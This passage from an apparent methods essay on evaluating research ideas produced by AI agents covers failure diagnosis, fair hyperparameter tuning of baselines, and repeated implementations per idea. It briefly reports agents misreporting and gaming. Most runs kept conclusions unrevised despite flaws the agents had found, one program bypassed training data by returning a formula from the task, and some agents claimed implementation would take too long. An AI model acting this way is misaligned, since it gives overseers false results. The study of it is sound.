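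The low share of implementation errors partly reflects the choice of tasks, since Wang and colleagues selected studies that need little computing power. In a smaller set of tasks about how neural networks behave, heavier computing demands made implementation and execution the main sources of failure. Their agents also date from about August 2025, and today's coding models are considerably stronger.

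Fei and colleagues also found that engineering problems, which include crashes, numerical errors and trouble with files and commands, made up only 7.9% of all the failures they recorded. Implementation failures were more common than this figure suggests, because it leaves out code that departs from the stated method, which would be an implementation failure in the table above. They count such code separately, under "grounding and faithfulness", and found it in 72.1% of runs. A design failure, an experiment that did not test its stated hypothesis, appeared in 52.5% of runs.

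The average run contained about 16 different kinds of failure, so a failed run may not have a single cause. Fixing one fault can leave enough others to make a good idea look bad. In 82.5% of runs, an agent identified a critical flaw in its own work but still reported its conclusion unrevised. A designer can collect the flaws that agents identified as leads for the diagnosis with little effort.

Ideas can be rejected too early even when the engineering is good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents debugged graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without human help, except for one bug in the agent software. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as conference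 reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents dropped these hypotheses after quick tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent was looking for a way to detect when new tables of data differ from those a model has handled before. It considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. In its paper, the agent argued that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

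These were failures of experimental design under the classification above, but the agents recorded them as failures of ideas. Testing for a known effect on the same small data sets might have shown that the tests were too weak. The study does not establish that the rejected hypotheses were good. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. In a rerun of one question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent similarly spent most of its budget moving between hypotheses before testing any at a larger scale.

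### SAGE, an automatic diagnostician

Many research agents respond to a failure by writing a single reflection on what went wrong and acting on it, so they choose a fix based on the first plausible cause. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu et al., 2026) presents SAGE, a system that considers several causes before choosing a fix.

1. If a run produced no measurement, SAGE sends the program for repair.
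2. For other failures, it summarises how the score changed over successive attempts, for example whether it levelled off or swung about.
3. A language model proposes three to five causes. It must cite evidence from the run for each and label it as a fault in the method or in the experimental design. If all the causes have the same label, or if any lacks evidence, the model tries again.
4. A separate critic, instructed to be sceptical, checks each cause against its evidence, corrects the label if necessary and scores the severity from 0 to 1.
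5. A fixed rule turns the label and severity of the most severe cause into an action.
6. Another model judges whether the run produced valid data. If it answers yes with a confidence of at least 0.6, SAGE may not discard the hypothesis and revises the method instead.

The fixed rule in step 5 is:

| Severity | Fault in the method | Fault in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Accept the result | Accept the result |
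| 0.4 to 0.5 | Make a small local fix | Make a small local fix |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Keep the hypothesis, revise the method | Revise the design |
| 0.8 and above | Abandon the hypothesis | Replace the design |

The rule makes decisions easy to audit because the same diagnosis always leads to the same action, but it does not affect whether the diagnosis is right.

SAGE obtained task-relevant measurements for 11 of 12 research topics, against 5 for the same system with ordinary reflection. A crash in the surrounding software and a failed call to the language model caused two of the comparison system's failures, and neither was related to its reflection method. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the comparison system on 5 of 10. The comparison system also made at most two repair attempts per topic, while SAGE often made three or more, so some of the improvement may come from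 the extra attempts.

Ma and colleagues report no comparison of SAGE's diagnoses with known causes. They measured the quality of the finished papers, which a language model marked lower when they removed parts of the system. They also measured the stability of the decision rule, and none of 26 decisions changed when they shifted the severity thresholds by 0.05. If a measurement recovers after a fix, that is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because a program that an agent has rewritten three times may start working for reasons unrelated to the cause the agent named. In one case, a forecasting error came out implausibly large, and SAGE attributed the problem to the denominator of the error formula and corrected it. That diagnosis is more convincing because anyone can check it by reading the formula.

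SAGE abandoned hypotheses on two topics, and both times its log lists a "phantom run" as a cause, once with a note that there was no usable data. The safeguard in step 6 protects a hypothesis only when the data are valid, so SAGE may still discard a hypothesis when the run failed in execution. This may be a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it is backwards for a designer who wants to label ideas, because a failed run is not evidence against the hypothesis.

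Failures with planted causes would test a diagnostician directly. A tester could insert bugs into 100 working programs, write faithful programs for 100 ideas already known to be useless, then mix the two groups and ask for diagnoses. Suppose the diagnostician blames the implementation for 90 of the buggy programs and 40 of the faithful ones. Only 69% of its implementation verdicts (90 out of 130) are correct, and it has wrongly excused 40 useless ideas. A third group, with deliberately flawed experiments, would test whether it recognises faults in experimental design.

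### The same repair budget for every idea

On their own, agents tend to repair too little. When Trehan and Chopra's system had only one hypothesis for each idea, even minor coding errors led it to revise the whole idea. Zimmer and colleagues saw agents skip approaches because they would "take too long to implement", although writing the code typically took less than a minute.

The rule for memory errors shows how to set a minimum amount of debugging. Before an agent may report that a method doesn't scale, it must clear the processor's memory between experiments, reduce what the program stores, process the network's layers one at a time, and find out which step causes the spike in memory use. A designer can write similar lists for other common failures.

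Repairs also need a limit, because unlimited repair gives favoured ideas more chances to succeed. Every idea should get the same number of attempts or the same amount of compute, and only a failed check should trigger a repair, never a low score. The team should keep the last version that passes the checks, even if an earlier one scored higher. With noise of 1 point in each score, the best of five versions of a useless idea will look about 1.2 points better than the baseline on average. A team that repairs only the ideas it likes and keeps the best version of each will therefore see gains even from useless ideas.

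When every idea gets the same debugging budget, ideas whose code starts with more bugs are less likely to get a fair test. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of removing one bug, and every idea gets five attempts. A program with one bug ends up correct 99.8% of the time, but a program with four bugs only 53% of the time. The designer should record how often each kind of idea ends as undetermined. If complex ideas do so far more often, the evaluation is still biased against them because more of their results are missing. The designer then has to decide how to reward those failed runs.

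Stopping without a verdict is still better than inventing one. On the one topic where SAGE never obtained a measurement, it used up its budget and stopped without writing a paper, while the comparison system wrote one with unsupported claims.

### Bad execution as an excuse

Duhem argued that a failed test can always be blamed on some assumption other than the idea, so a proposer can answer every failure by saying that the test was badly executed. This excuse becomes less plausible with each failure. With *g* at 30% and *a* at 70%, the chance that the idea is good falls from 11% after one failed test to about 1% after three, as long as a fault in one test doesn't make a fault in the next more likely. Running the same buggy program three times doesn't meet that condition, because the bug is present in every run, so the second and third failures add no evidence against the idea.

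Psychologists have tested this defence directly. A large project published in 2015 repeated 100 psychology studies, and many of the original effects did not reappear. Some of the original researchers had objected to the design of the replication before it began. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) re-examined ten of these disputed replications, only one of which had found a statistically significant effect. The team revised the protocols, had experts formally review them before collecting data, and then ran both the old and revised protocols in several laboratories. The median study had about 1,280 participants in total.

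They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications | 0.11 |
| Old replication protocol, run again | 0.04 |
| Revised protocol | 0.05 |

The revised protocols produced effects 0.002 or 0.014 larger on average, depending on the method of analysis, so expert review of the procedure did almost nothing to restore the original findings. Because the laboratories ran both protocols, the comparison separates the quality of the protocol from the size of the sample.

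The result shows that a plausible complaint about execution can be wrong, even when the people who know the effect best make it in advance. It doesn't show that execution rarely matters. If the true effects were close to zero, no protocol could have revealed them, and trained researchers ran these replications following written procedures. When coding agents depart from their stated methods in most runs, bad execution is initially a more plausible explanation for a failed run.

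The same design works in machine learning. A proposer who blames a failed run on the execution should name the fault before anyone reruns the experiment. The team then repairs that fault and compares the old and repaired programs using new seeds. If the repaired program does no better, the result counts against the proposer's explanation.

Successful runs need the same scrutiny as failed ones, because a team that looks for bugs only after failures will correct only the errors that hurt its ideas. In one task that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent had to learn the solution of an equation from training data. Its program never read the data and achieved almost zero error by returning a formula from the task description.

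## Giving every idea the same tuning effort

A program can follow its specification exactly and still get a misleading score, because the score also depends on the hyperparameters someone chose. In the invented example of the two image classifiers, the one with the new activation function won only because the team tuned it for a week and did not tune the old one.

A new method can get more tuning than its baseline without anyone cheating. Researchers run the method many times while developing it and adjust its settings whenever a result disappoints them. They need the baseline only for comparison, so they run it once with default settings or copy its score from an earlier paper.

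Default settings can be very poor. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image classifier on 1% of the images in a common data set. Typical default values for the learning rate and weight decay gave about 46% accuracy, and the best values gave about 58%. A new method that added nothing could therefore have appeared to gain about 12 points if its inventors tuned it but kept the baseline at the default values.

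### Old methods that caught up

Several teams have gone back to published comparisons and tuned the baselines properly. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) did so in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* for MovieLens 10M, a collection of film ratings used to test how well recommender systems predict a user's rating of a film. Over five years, researchers had reported much lower errors with a series of new methods than with matrix factorization, an older method that describes each user and film by a list of numbers and predicts the rating from the two lists.

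In published comparisons, one version of matrix factorization had an error of 0.8197. When Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully and reran it, they got 0.7633, about the same as the best new method's 0.7634. They then added two techniques from about a decade earlier, which use the date of each rating and the list of films each user had watched, and the error fell to 0.7523.

Two of the published baselines were essentially the same method under different names, yet their errors were 0.8256 and 0.803, which was an early clue to the problem. The usual statistics could not reveal it. Standard deviation, for example, measures how much results vary within one set-up, and a poor set-up can give very consistent results. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for its result with the baseline that Rendle and colleagues later improved by 0.056.

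Rendle and colleagues contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a public contest on the same task, where teams got credit for a low error however they achieved it. Teams using plain matrix factorization got errors ranging from 0.9094 down to 0.8985, and a difference of 0.01 counted as large in the contest. The contest encouraged people to keep improving an old method. A reward for new ideas does not encourage that work, so its designer has to provide for it separately.

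Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a similar pattern in metric learning, where a network places images in a space so that similar ones lie close together. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on three data sets, with the same network throughout. Each method got 50 rounds of an automatic search for its best settings, with each round training the network on four different splits of the training data, and they then trained with the best settings ten times. On pictures of birds, the contrastive loss put a matching image first 68.1% of the time, more often than any of the other 13 methods. On cars and shop products, it was 3 to 4 percentage points behind the best method.

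Tuning explains only part of this correction. The low baseline scores seem to come partly from a 2016 paper whose programs for the two oldest methods used a small fraction of the available comparisons between images. One of those programs also set a hyperparameter to 1, although the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores. Some also gave the new method a stronger network than the baseline, and most chose settings using test scores.

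Brigato and colleagues then compared the standard classifier with eight specialised methods for learning from few images. They tuned every method with the same search on each of six data sets. The search covered the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any settings specific to the method, with 100 or 250 trials depending on the data set. They chose each method's settings on validation images, trained it ten times with those settings and scored it on separate test images. The standard classifier averaged 67.9%, behind one specialised method at 68.7% and ahead of all the others, the best of which reached 64.9%.

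Three of the original papers used conditions similar enough for a rough comparison. Tuning raised their baselines by about 12, 6 and 18 points over the published scores. The scores of the new methods in those papers changed much less, by about −0.5, −2 and +5 points, presumably because their inventors had already tuned them. The last of these methods originally beat its baseline by about 5 points, but was 8 points behind after both were tuned with the same search.

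The comparison may favour the standard classifier a little. The team used preliminary runs of that classifier to decide how long to train and how many settings to try, and could not reconstruct part of one specialised method from its published description. Rendle and colleagues also concede that the newer recommender methods might improve with more tuning. These studies are good evidence that the published gains were wrong, but weaker evidence that the new methods are worthless. Errors in published gains also matter to anyone who takes training labels from papers.

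### Faster optimizers for language models

The same problem persists in current research. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and inventors of newer optimizers have commonly claimed that theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It defines speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss (a measure of prediction error), divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

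They tuned the optimizers in three phases:

1. On six small set-ups, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a fixed grid. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until no change helped.
2. They then picked out the hyperparameters whose best value shifted with the size of the model or the amount of text, and tuned only these on six larger set-ups. AdamW had four such hyperparameters, while Muon had only the learning rate.
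3. For the largest models, they fitted a formula that predicts the best values from the smaller runs. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters found nothing that beat the predicted values by more than 0.003.

Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many earlier papers had used. This speedup is as large as the gain reported for most of the new optimizers. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the best were about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

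Better tuning of the baseline accounts for much of the drop from 2 to 1.4. The drop from 1.4 to 1.1 comes from model size, because the alternatives help larger models less even when every optimizer is well tuned. The inventors of one optimizer, Soap, had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

A fair comparison requires tuning each method separately, not giving them all the same settings. The optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, warns that unequal tuning can bias a comparison in either direction. Leaving AdamW untuned makes a new method look too good, while running the new method with AdamW's settings makes it look too bad.

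Some advantages remain after equal tuning. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) used one tuning protocol to compare seven optimizers on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Nothing beat AdamW on two of the four data sets, and on a third the winners were ahead by less than 0.3%. On the fourth, a language task, Muon and one other optimizer beat it by six to seven perplexity points. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a speed-up of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, and 20–30% for a new variant. The larger figure still needs an independent check, because the paper introduced the variant itself and the researchers chose the settings by hand in the largest test, with 8 billion parameters.

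The latest results from the AlgoPerf benchmark show how easily an idea can get credit for good tuning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 entries, each of which had to use one configuration for nine tasks. The second-place entry was labelled AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a long-term memory of past steps to AdamW. It phased this memory in over 500,000 steps, but training lasted only roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the memory had little effect. The entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, in which the memory did take effect, finished twelfth.

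The benchmark team also separated the effect of Muon's settings from the effect of its code. One version of the code repeats Muon's extra calculations on every processor, and a faster version divides them among the processors. The benchmark score runs from 0 to 1.

| | Simple code | Faster code |
|---|---|---|
| First settings | 0.297 | 0.314 |
| Better settings | 0.383 | 0.423 |

The better settings added 0.086 with the simple code and 0.109 with the faster code. The faster code added 0.017 with the first settings and 0.040 with the better ones. Settings mattered more in both cases, but each improvement added more when the other was already in place. The share of the gain due to tuning therefore depends on which code the team starts from.

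### The best score to expect from a given budget

If more tuning raises scores, a score is hard to interpret without knowing the tuning budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best score after one trial, two trials and so on, where each trial tests different settings. This matches one of the earlier definitions of quality, the best score within a budget, with the budget measured in trials. Researchers can estimate these expected scores without additional runs if they chose the settings at random and kept all the scores.

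Suppose the researcher has tried *B* settings and sorted the scores from lowest to highest, *v*₁ to *v*_B. The expected best of *n* trials is then

E[best of *n*] = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ [(*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ]

The term (*i*/*B*)ⁿ is the chance that *n* random draws from the list all score *v*ᵢ or lower. Subtracting the chance that they all score below *v*ᵢ leaves the chance that *v*ᵢ is the best of them. The formula multiplies each score by this chance and adds up the results.

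For example, suppose method A scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 with five random settings, and method B scores 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. With two trials of a method, the chances that the best result is its lowest, second-lowest, middle, second-highest or highest score are 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%, respectively.

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 77.9 |

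Method A is better for someone who can run only one trial, and method B for anyone who can run two or more. A researcher who gave A five trials and B one would expect A to win by 3.6 points, while one who gave B five and A one would expect B to win by 5.9 points.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The original formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which wastes one of the draws. Averaging the best score over every pair of different trials gives 73 for A and 75 for B, compared with 72.8 and 74 in the table. For five trials, the corrected estimate is the highest score observed, 74 for A and 80 for B, so it depends on a single run. It is therefore better to run many more trials than the largest budget of interest.

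Real methods cross over in the same way. Dodge and colleagues trained a small neural network and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to judge the sentiment of sentences, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about 10 trials, and the network was better after that. Kasimbeg and colleagues drew similar curves in 2026 from 100 settings for each of four optimizers. DiLoCo led for budgets of up to about five trials, because only 1% of its settings did badly. Muon and NAdamW overtook it as the budget grew.

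Measuring the budget in time instead of trials can also change the comparison. In Dodge and colleagues' experiments, one training run took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, which also needed a graphics processor. A researcher could run about 250 trials of logistic regression in the time it takes to run ten of the network.

### A procedure for equal tuning

A designer who wants scores that are comparable across ideas can proceed as follows.

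1. **Declare the budget.** Before any runs, state the number of trials and the processor time for each idea. If a trial of one idea takes five times as long as a trial of another, the two limits conflict, and the designer must say which one applies.
2. **Fix the search spaces.** For each hyperparameter, write down the range and how to draw values from it. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, want these ranges to stay the same for every data set, because people who pick a new range for each one bring in their own knowledge of what works there. If the best value falls at the edge of a range, a rule set in advance should decide whether to widen it.
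3. **Search for the baseline too.** The baseline gets the same budget, with ranges suited to its own hyperparameters. One search can serve every idea on a task until the data, hardware or length of training changes.
4. **Draw settings at random and keep every score.** An automatic search that learns from earlier trials may find good settings sooner, but its trials are no longer independent, so the formula for the expected best does not apply.
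5. **Run the winner again.** Choose the best setting on validation data, then retrain with new seeds and score the result on data that played no part in the search, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.
6. **Report the curve.** Plot the expected best score against the budget for the idea and the baseline. If the two curves cross, state the budget at which they do.

A loop that tests 1,000 ideas with 20 trials each needs 20,000 training runs, even if it implements each idea only once. *ARO* (2026), which proposes another optimizer for language models, calls exhaustive tuning prohibitively expensive for large models trained on large amounts of text. Instead, it tunes the learning rate directly at each model size, without extrapolating from smaller models.

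Tuning only the learning rate is a reasonable minimum. Across nine varied tasks, Teja S and colleagues found that tuning Adam's learning rate and leaving its other settings at their defaults was the most reliable option, even with large tuning budgets. A designer could try four or five learning rates for every idea, then run the full search on the leading ideas and on a random sample of the rest. The designer could then use the random sample to estimate how many good ideas the small search missed.

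Stopping poor trials early also saves compute, and Brigato and colleagues relied on it, but it is risky when methods improve at different rates. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times during training, so they recommend comparing only finished runs. If the designer stops trials early, every idea should at least run until its learning rate begins its final decline, since much of the crossing happens then.

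### Why equal trials are not equal effort

Even when every idea gets the same number of trials, some searches are easier than others. Suppose good settings fill half of a well-chosen range for a familiar method but only a tenth of a cautious, wide range for a new one. Five random trials will find a good setting 97% of the time for the familiar method but only 41% of the time for the new one. The earlier AlgoPerf comparison of a narrow and a broad range for AdamW showed a similar effect with 20 trials. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can make such comparisons fair, because nobody can measure how much past experience went into the range for a popular model.

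Ideas with more hyperparameters can also be harder to search. If an idea has one new hyperparameter and a fifth of its range is good, 20 random trials will almost certainly find a good value. If it has three, each with a fifth of its range good, and all must be right together, less than 1% of combinations are good, and 20 trials will find one only 15% of the time. But the number of hyperparameters doesn't reliably predict the difficulty. In the 2026 AlgoPerf searches, 70% of settings did badly for NAdamW, which had three hyperparameters to tune, compared with 1% for DiLoCo, which had four.

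Like ease of implementation, ease of tuning should count toward an idea's quality only if the designer's definition of quality includes it. A designer who wants to know how well the idea works with good settings should look at the far end of the curve. If the curve is still rising at the last trial, the measurement is incomplete.

Tuning budgets leave out the tuning done while a method was being invented. Dodge and colleagues estimated the amount of this tuning for BiDAF, a well-known model for answering questions about a text. Its inventors published a score but did not describe their search. With random search, a researcher would need about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, to expect to match that score. Of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

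Automated research makes part of this hidden work visible because the system can log every run. Runs that the executor makes while repairing a program should count towards the tuning budget if it sees their scores. Otherwise, an executor that tries six learning rates during debugging gets six extra tuning trials outside the budget. Logging cannot capture what the executor learned from its training data, which includes many AdamW configurations but none for an optimizer that the ideator has just proposed.

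Familiar methods also start from good defaults, which usually puts new ideas at a disadvantage in an automated loop. The executor edits the baseline's code, so the new idea inherits settings chosen for the baseline. For example, if an idea gives hard images more weight and the average weight becomes 2 instead of 1, plain gradient descent takes steps twice as large, as if the learning rate had doubled. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, a learning rate at twice its best value was enough to eliminate Soap's lead over another optimizer. An ideator rewarded on untuned runs would learn to propose ideas that work at the baseline's settings. Including the learning rate in every search, with values well above and below the baseline's, removes the most obvious part of this bias.

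Some choices never enter a search because nobody thinks of them as settings. Rendle and colleagues mention centring the data, shuffling it, stopping early and choosing the starting values, all of which experienced users do without reporting them. Wen and colleagues found that the inventors of the Sophia optimizer had tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, correctly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text. This greatly lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

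Two careful teams can therefore tune every method and still disagree. At about the same time as Wen and colleagues, Semenov and colleagues compared optimizers for language models and ranked AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues found Muon better than Mars. They attribute the difference mainly to batch size, since the other team's most thoroughly tuned runs processed at most 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per step and their own processed at least 400,000. On larger models, Wen and colleagues also searched higher learning rates and tuned Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the network. This explanation comes from only one of the teams, but it suggests that the designer should tune batch size too, or at least report which batch sizes were tested.

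A designer can test the whole procedure by disguising the baseline as a new idea. The designer rewrites the baseline under a new name, tunes it with the usual search, and compares it with the original tuned baseline. Over several repetitions, the average gain should be close to zero. If it is half a point, the procedure is probably inflating the gains of real ideas by half a point too.

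## Implementing the same idea several times

Two programs can follow a specification equally well, get the same tuning and still score differently. In an early round of their study, Ning and colleagues had a language model write three programs from one specification, which was to give a small classifier products of pairs of input features alongside the features themselves. One program included the squares of the features and beat the baseline by 2.16 percentage points. Another left the squares out and beat it by 0.43 points. The third computed the products before rescaling the features, trained with a lower learning rate, and finished 1.73 points below the baseline. The test set had only 231 examples, so these gaps amount to a handful of answers. Still, someone who saw only one program would have judged the idea good, marginal or harmful depending on which one they saw.

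To find out how much of a score belongs to the idea, someone has to implement the idea several times and average the results.

### Programs and seeds

The executor writes *J* fresh implementations of each idea and trains each one with *K* seeds. The idea's score is the mean of all *J* × *K* runs. If the effects of program and seed are independent, the variance of this mean around the idea's expected score *Q*ₑ is

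*v* = *s*_M²/*J* + *s*_R²/(*JK*)

Here *s*_M is the standard deviation between programs for the same idea, and *s*_R is the standard deviation between seeds of the same program. Adding programs reduces both terms, while adding seeds reduces only the *s*_R term.

Suppose the true quality of ideas has a standard deviation of 1 point, *s*_M is also 1 point, and *s*_R is 0.5 points. Differences in idea quality then account for 1/(1 + *v*) of the variance in the measured scores. Statisticians call this share the reliability of the score, or the intraclass correlation.

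| Programs | Seeds for each | Total runs | Variance *v* | Share due to the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Running one program four times is hardly better than running it once, while running four programs once each raises the share to 0.76. With one program, the share cannot exceed 0.50, however many seeds are used. An error bar from five seeds of one program therefore leaves out the variation between programs, which is the larger source of noise in this example.

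The share also limits how well anyone can predict the scores from the ideas alone. If it is 0.44, a perfect judge of ideas who knows nothing about the programs can explain only 44% of the variance in single-run results. When a designer tests an ideator's predictions against such results, the remaining 56% is not evidence of poor judgment.

The two standard deviations have to be estimated from data. Suppose four programs implement the same idea, each is trained with three seeds, and their mean scores are 81.0, 82.0, 80.4 and 82.6. The variance of these means is 0.97, but some of that is seed noise. If the seeds of one program have a variance of 0.30, averaging over three seeds leaves a third of that, or 0.10. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 0.87 between programs, so *s*_M is about 0.93 points. Four programs give only a rough estimate, so a designer should average the variances over many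 ideas.

### Spending a fixed budget

Let *c*_M be the cost of writing and checking one program and *c*_R the cost of one training run. An idea then costs *J*(*c*_M + *Kc*_R). For a fixed budget, the number of seeds that gives the smallest variance is

*K*\* = (*s*_R/*s*_M) × √(*c*_M/*c*_R)

Multiplying the variance by the budget gives (*s*_M² + *s*_R²/*K*)(*c*_M + *Kc*_R). When this is expanded, only two terms change with *K*: *s*_M²*c*_R*K*, which grows with the number of seeds, and *s*_R²*c*_M/*K*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so setting them equal and solving for *K* gives the rule.

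In the example, *s*_R/*s*_M is 0.5. If a coding model writes a program for $2 and a training run costs $10, *K*\* is 0.2, so the designer should use the minimum of one seed. A budget of $120 then pays for ten programs, and the variance is 0.125. With four seeds for each program, the same budget pays for only two complete programs, and the variance is 0.53.

More seeds make sense when programs are expensive. If a specialist spends days on each program, at a cost equal to 50 training runs, *K*\* is 3.5. Since *K* must be a whole number, a second seed is worthwhile only when a program costs more than 2*s*_M²/*s*_R² training runs, which is eight here. Tuning can push the cost past that point. If each program gets its own 20-trial search, those trials count toward its cost, and *K*\* rises to about 2.2.

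A larger model makes each training run more expensive, which lowers *c*_M/*c*_R unless the cost of writing the code also rises. So when training accounts for most of the cost and programs share their tuned settings, each additional run should normally use a new program.

The designer also has to choose between repeating ideas and testing more of them. With 400 programs, one can test 400 ideas once or 100 ideas four times. If the aim is to estimate the average quality of one kind of idea from a random sample, testing more ideas is better, because the standard error of the average is 0.075 points with 400 ideas and 0.115 with 100. Reinforcement learning benefits from this averaging, but a label for one particular idea does not. Repetition is therefore most useful for labeling individual ideas, deciding which idea to pursue, and measuring the noise in single-run rewards on a random sample of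 ideas.

### An audit of 3,048 attempts

Ning and colleagues applied this design to 31 tasks in which a program must classify the rows of a table, and collected 3,048 attempts in three rounds. The baseline was gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. In the last and largest round, they tested four ideas on each of 18 tasks: stop training early, drop uninformative features, remove the correlations between features (whitening), or replace the trees with a support vector machine, another standard classifier.

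Two executors implemented every idea, both using the language model DeepSeek Flash. One, the limited executor, could make four model calls and two repairs. The other was an agent that read and edited files in a session of about a dozen turns. The procedure for each task was as follows:

1. Freeze the four specifications before anyone writes code.
2. Have each executor write five programs per idea for choosing between the ideas, and twelve fresh programs per idea as a reference.
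3. Have a language model that cannot see the scores judge the fidelity of every program.
4. Score the five programs on development data and choose an idea by a fixed rule, such as the highest mean.
5. Measure the chosen idea by the average of its twelve reference programs on separate data, with three seeds for each.

The table gives the main results in points of accuracy. The loss is how far the chosen idea's reference programs scored below those of the task's best idea. Losses and gains include the penalties for failed or unfaithful programs.

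| | Limited executor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between programs | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Share of variance due to the idea, one run | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Loss when choosing by one program per idea | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Loss when choosing by the mean of five | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Gain of the selected program over the baseline | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gain of fresh programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |

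The choice of program mattered more than the seed, and over three-quarters of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. Programs that beat others for the same idea on the development data tended to beat them on the separate data too, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 for the two executors, so the differences between programs were not just due to chance in which examples were tested.

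Averaging the results of five programs per idea didn't clearly improve the choice of ideas. For the limited executor, the average loss didn't change. For the agent, it fell by 0.14 points, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.01 to a fall of 0.31. Choosing by the best of three programs instead of their mean made no clear difference for either executor.

Averaging had little left to correct in this study because the four ideas on each task differed so much in quality that the idea's share was already about 0.9 with a single run. In the earlier example, the share started at 0.44, and four programs raised it to 0.76. On 11 of the 18 tasks, the agent's loss was the same whether the choice used one program or five. A trained ideator may propose ideas that are much closer in quality. If their standard deviation were 0.5 points and the agent's noise stayed the same, the idea's share would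 be only about 0.18, and repetition would matter a great deal. The study also had too few informative tasks to rule out a modest benefit from repetition. A single task produced 61% of the limited executor's loss when it chose by the mean of five.

Ning and colleagues did find a difference when they compared the best-scoring program for the chosen idea with the twelve fresh programs for that idea on the separate data. The selected program was ahead by 0.38 points for the limited executor (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points for the agent (0.05 to 1.12). These leads are 78% and 56% of the selected programs' average gains over the baseline, although the gains are too uncertain for the percentages to be precise. An ideator rewarded with the score of its best program would thus get credit for a gain that mostly disappeared in new implementations of the idea.

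Much of the advantage came from a few tasks. On the median task, it was about 0.03 points for the limited executor and 0.02 for the agent. Removing each executor's most influential task lowered the average to 0.20 points for the limited executor and 0.14 for the agent. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that the judge had labelled faithful, the agent's advantage was 0.33 points, but removing one task reduced it to 0.01. The penalty for trusting the best program was therefore usually close to zero, but occasionally large.

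Their timing records are enough to apply the rule for *K*\* directly. Writing a program and judging it twice took 35 seconds for the limited executor and 46 for the agent, while one training run took 14 and 12 seconds. Each program therefore took as long as 2.6 training runs for the limited executor and 3.7 for the agent, well below the 13 and 9.5 at which a second seed would have been worthwhile. In the time needed for twelve programs with three seeds each, the limited executor could have completed 18 programs with one seed each, which would have cut the estimated variance from 0.120 to 0.088.

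The best allocation also depends on the type of idea. For early stopping, almost all the measured noise came from the seed, because the method holds back a random part of the data to decide when to stop. For whitening, almost all the noise came from the program. Using the same two standard deviations for every idea would give whitening too few programs or early stopping more than it needs.

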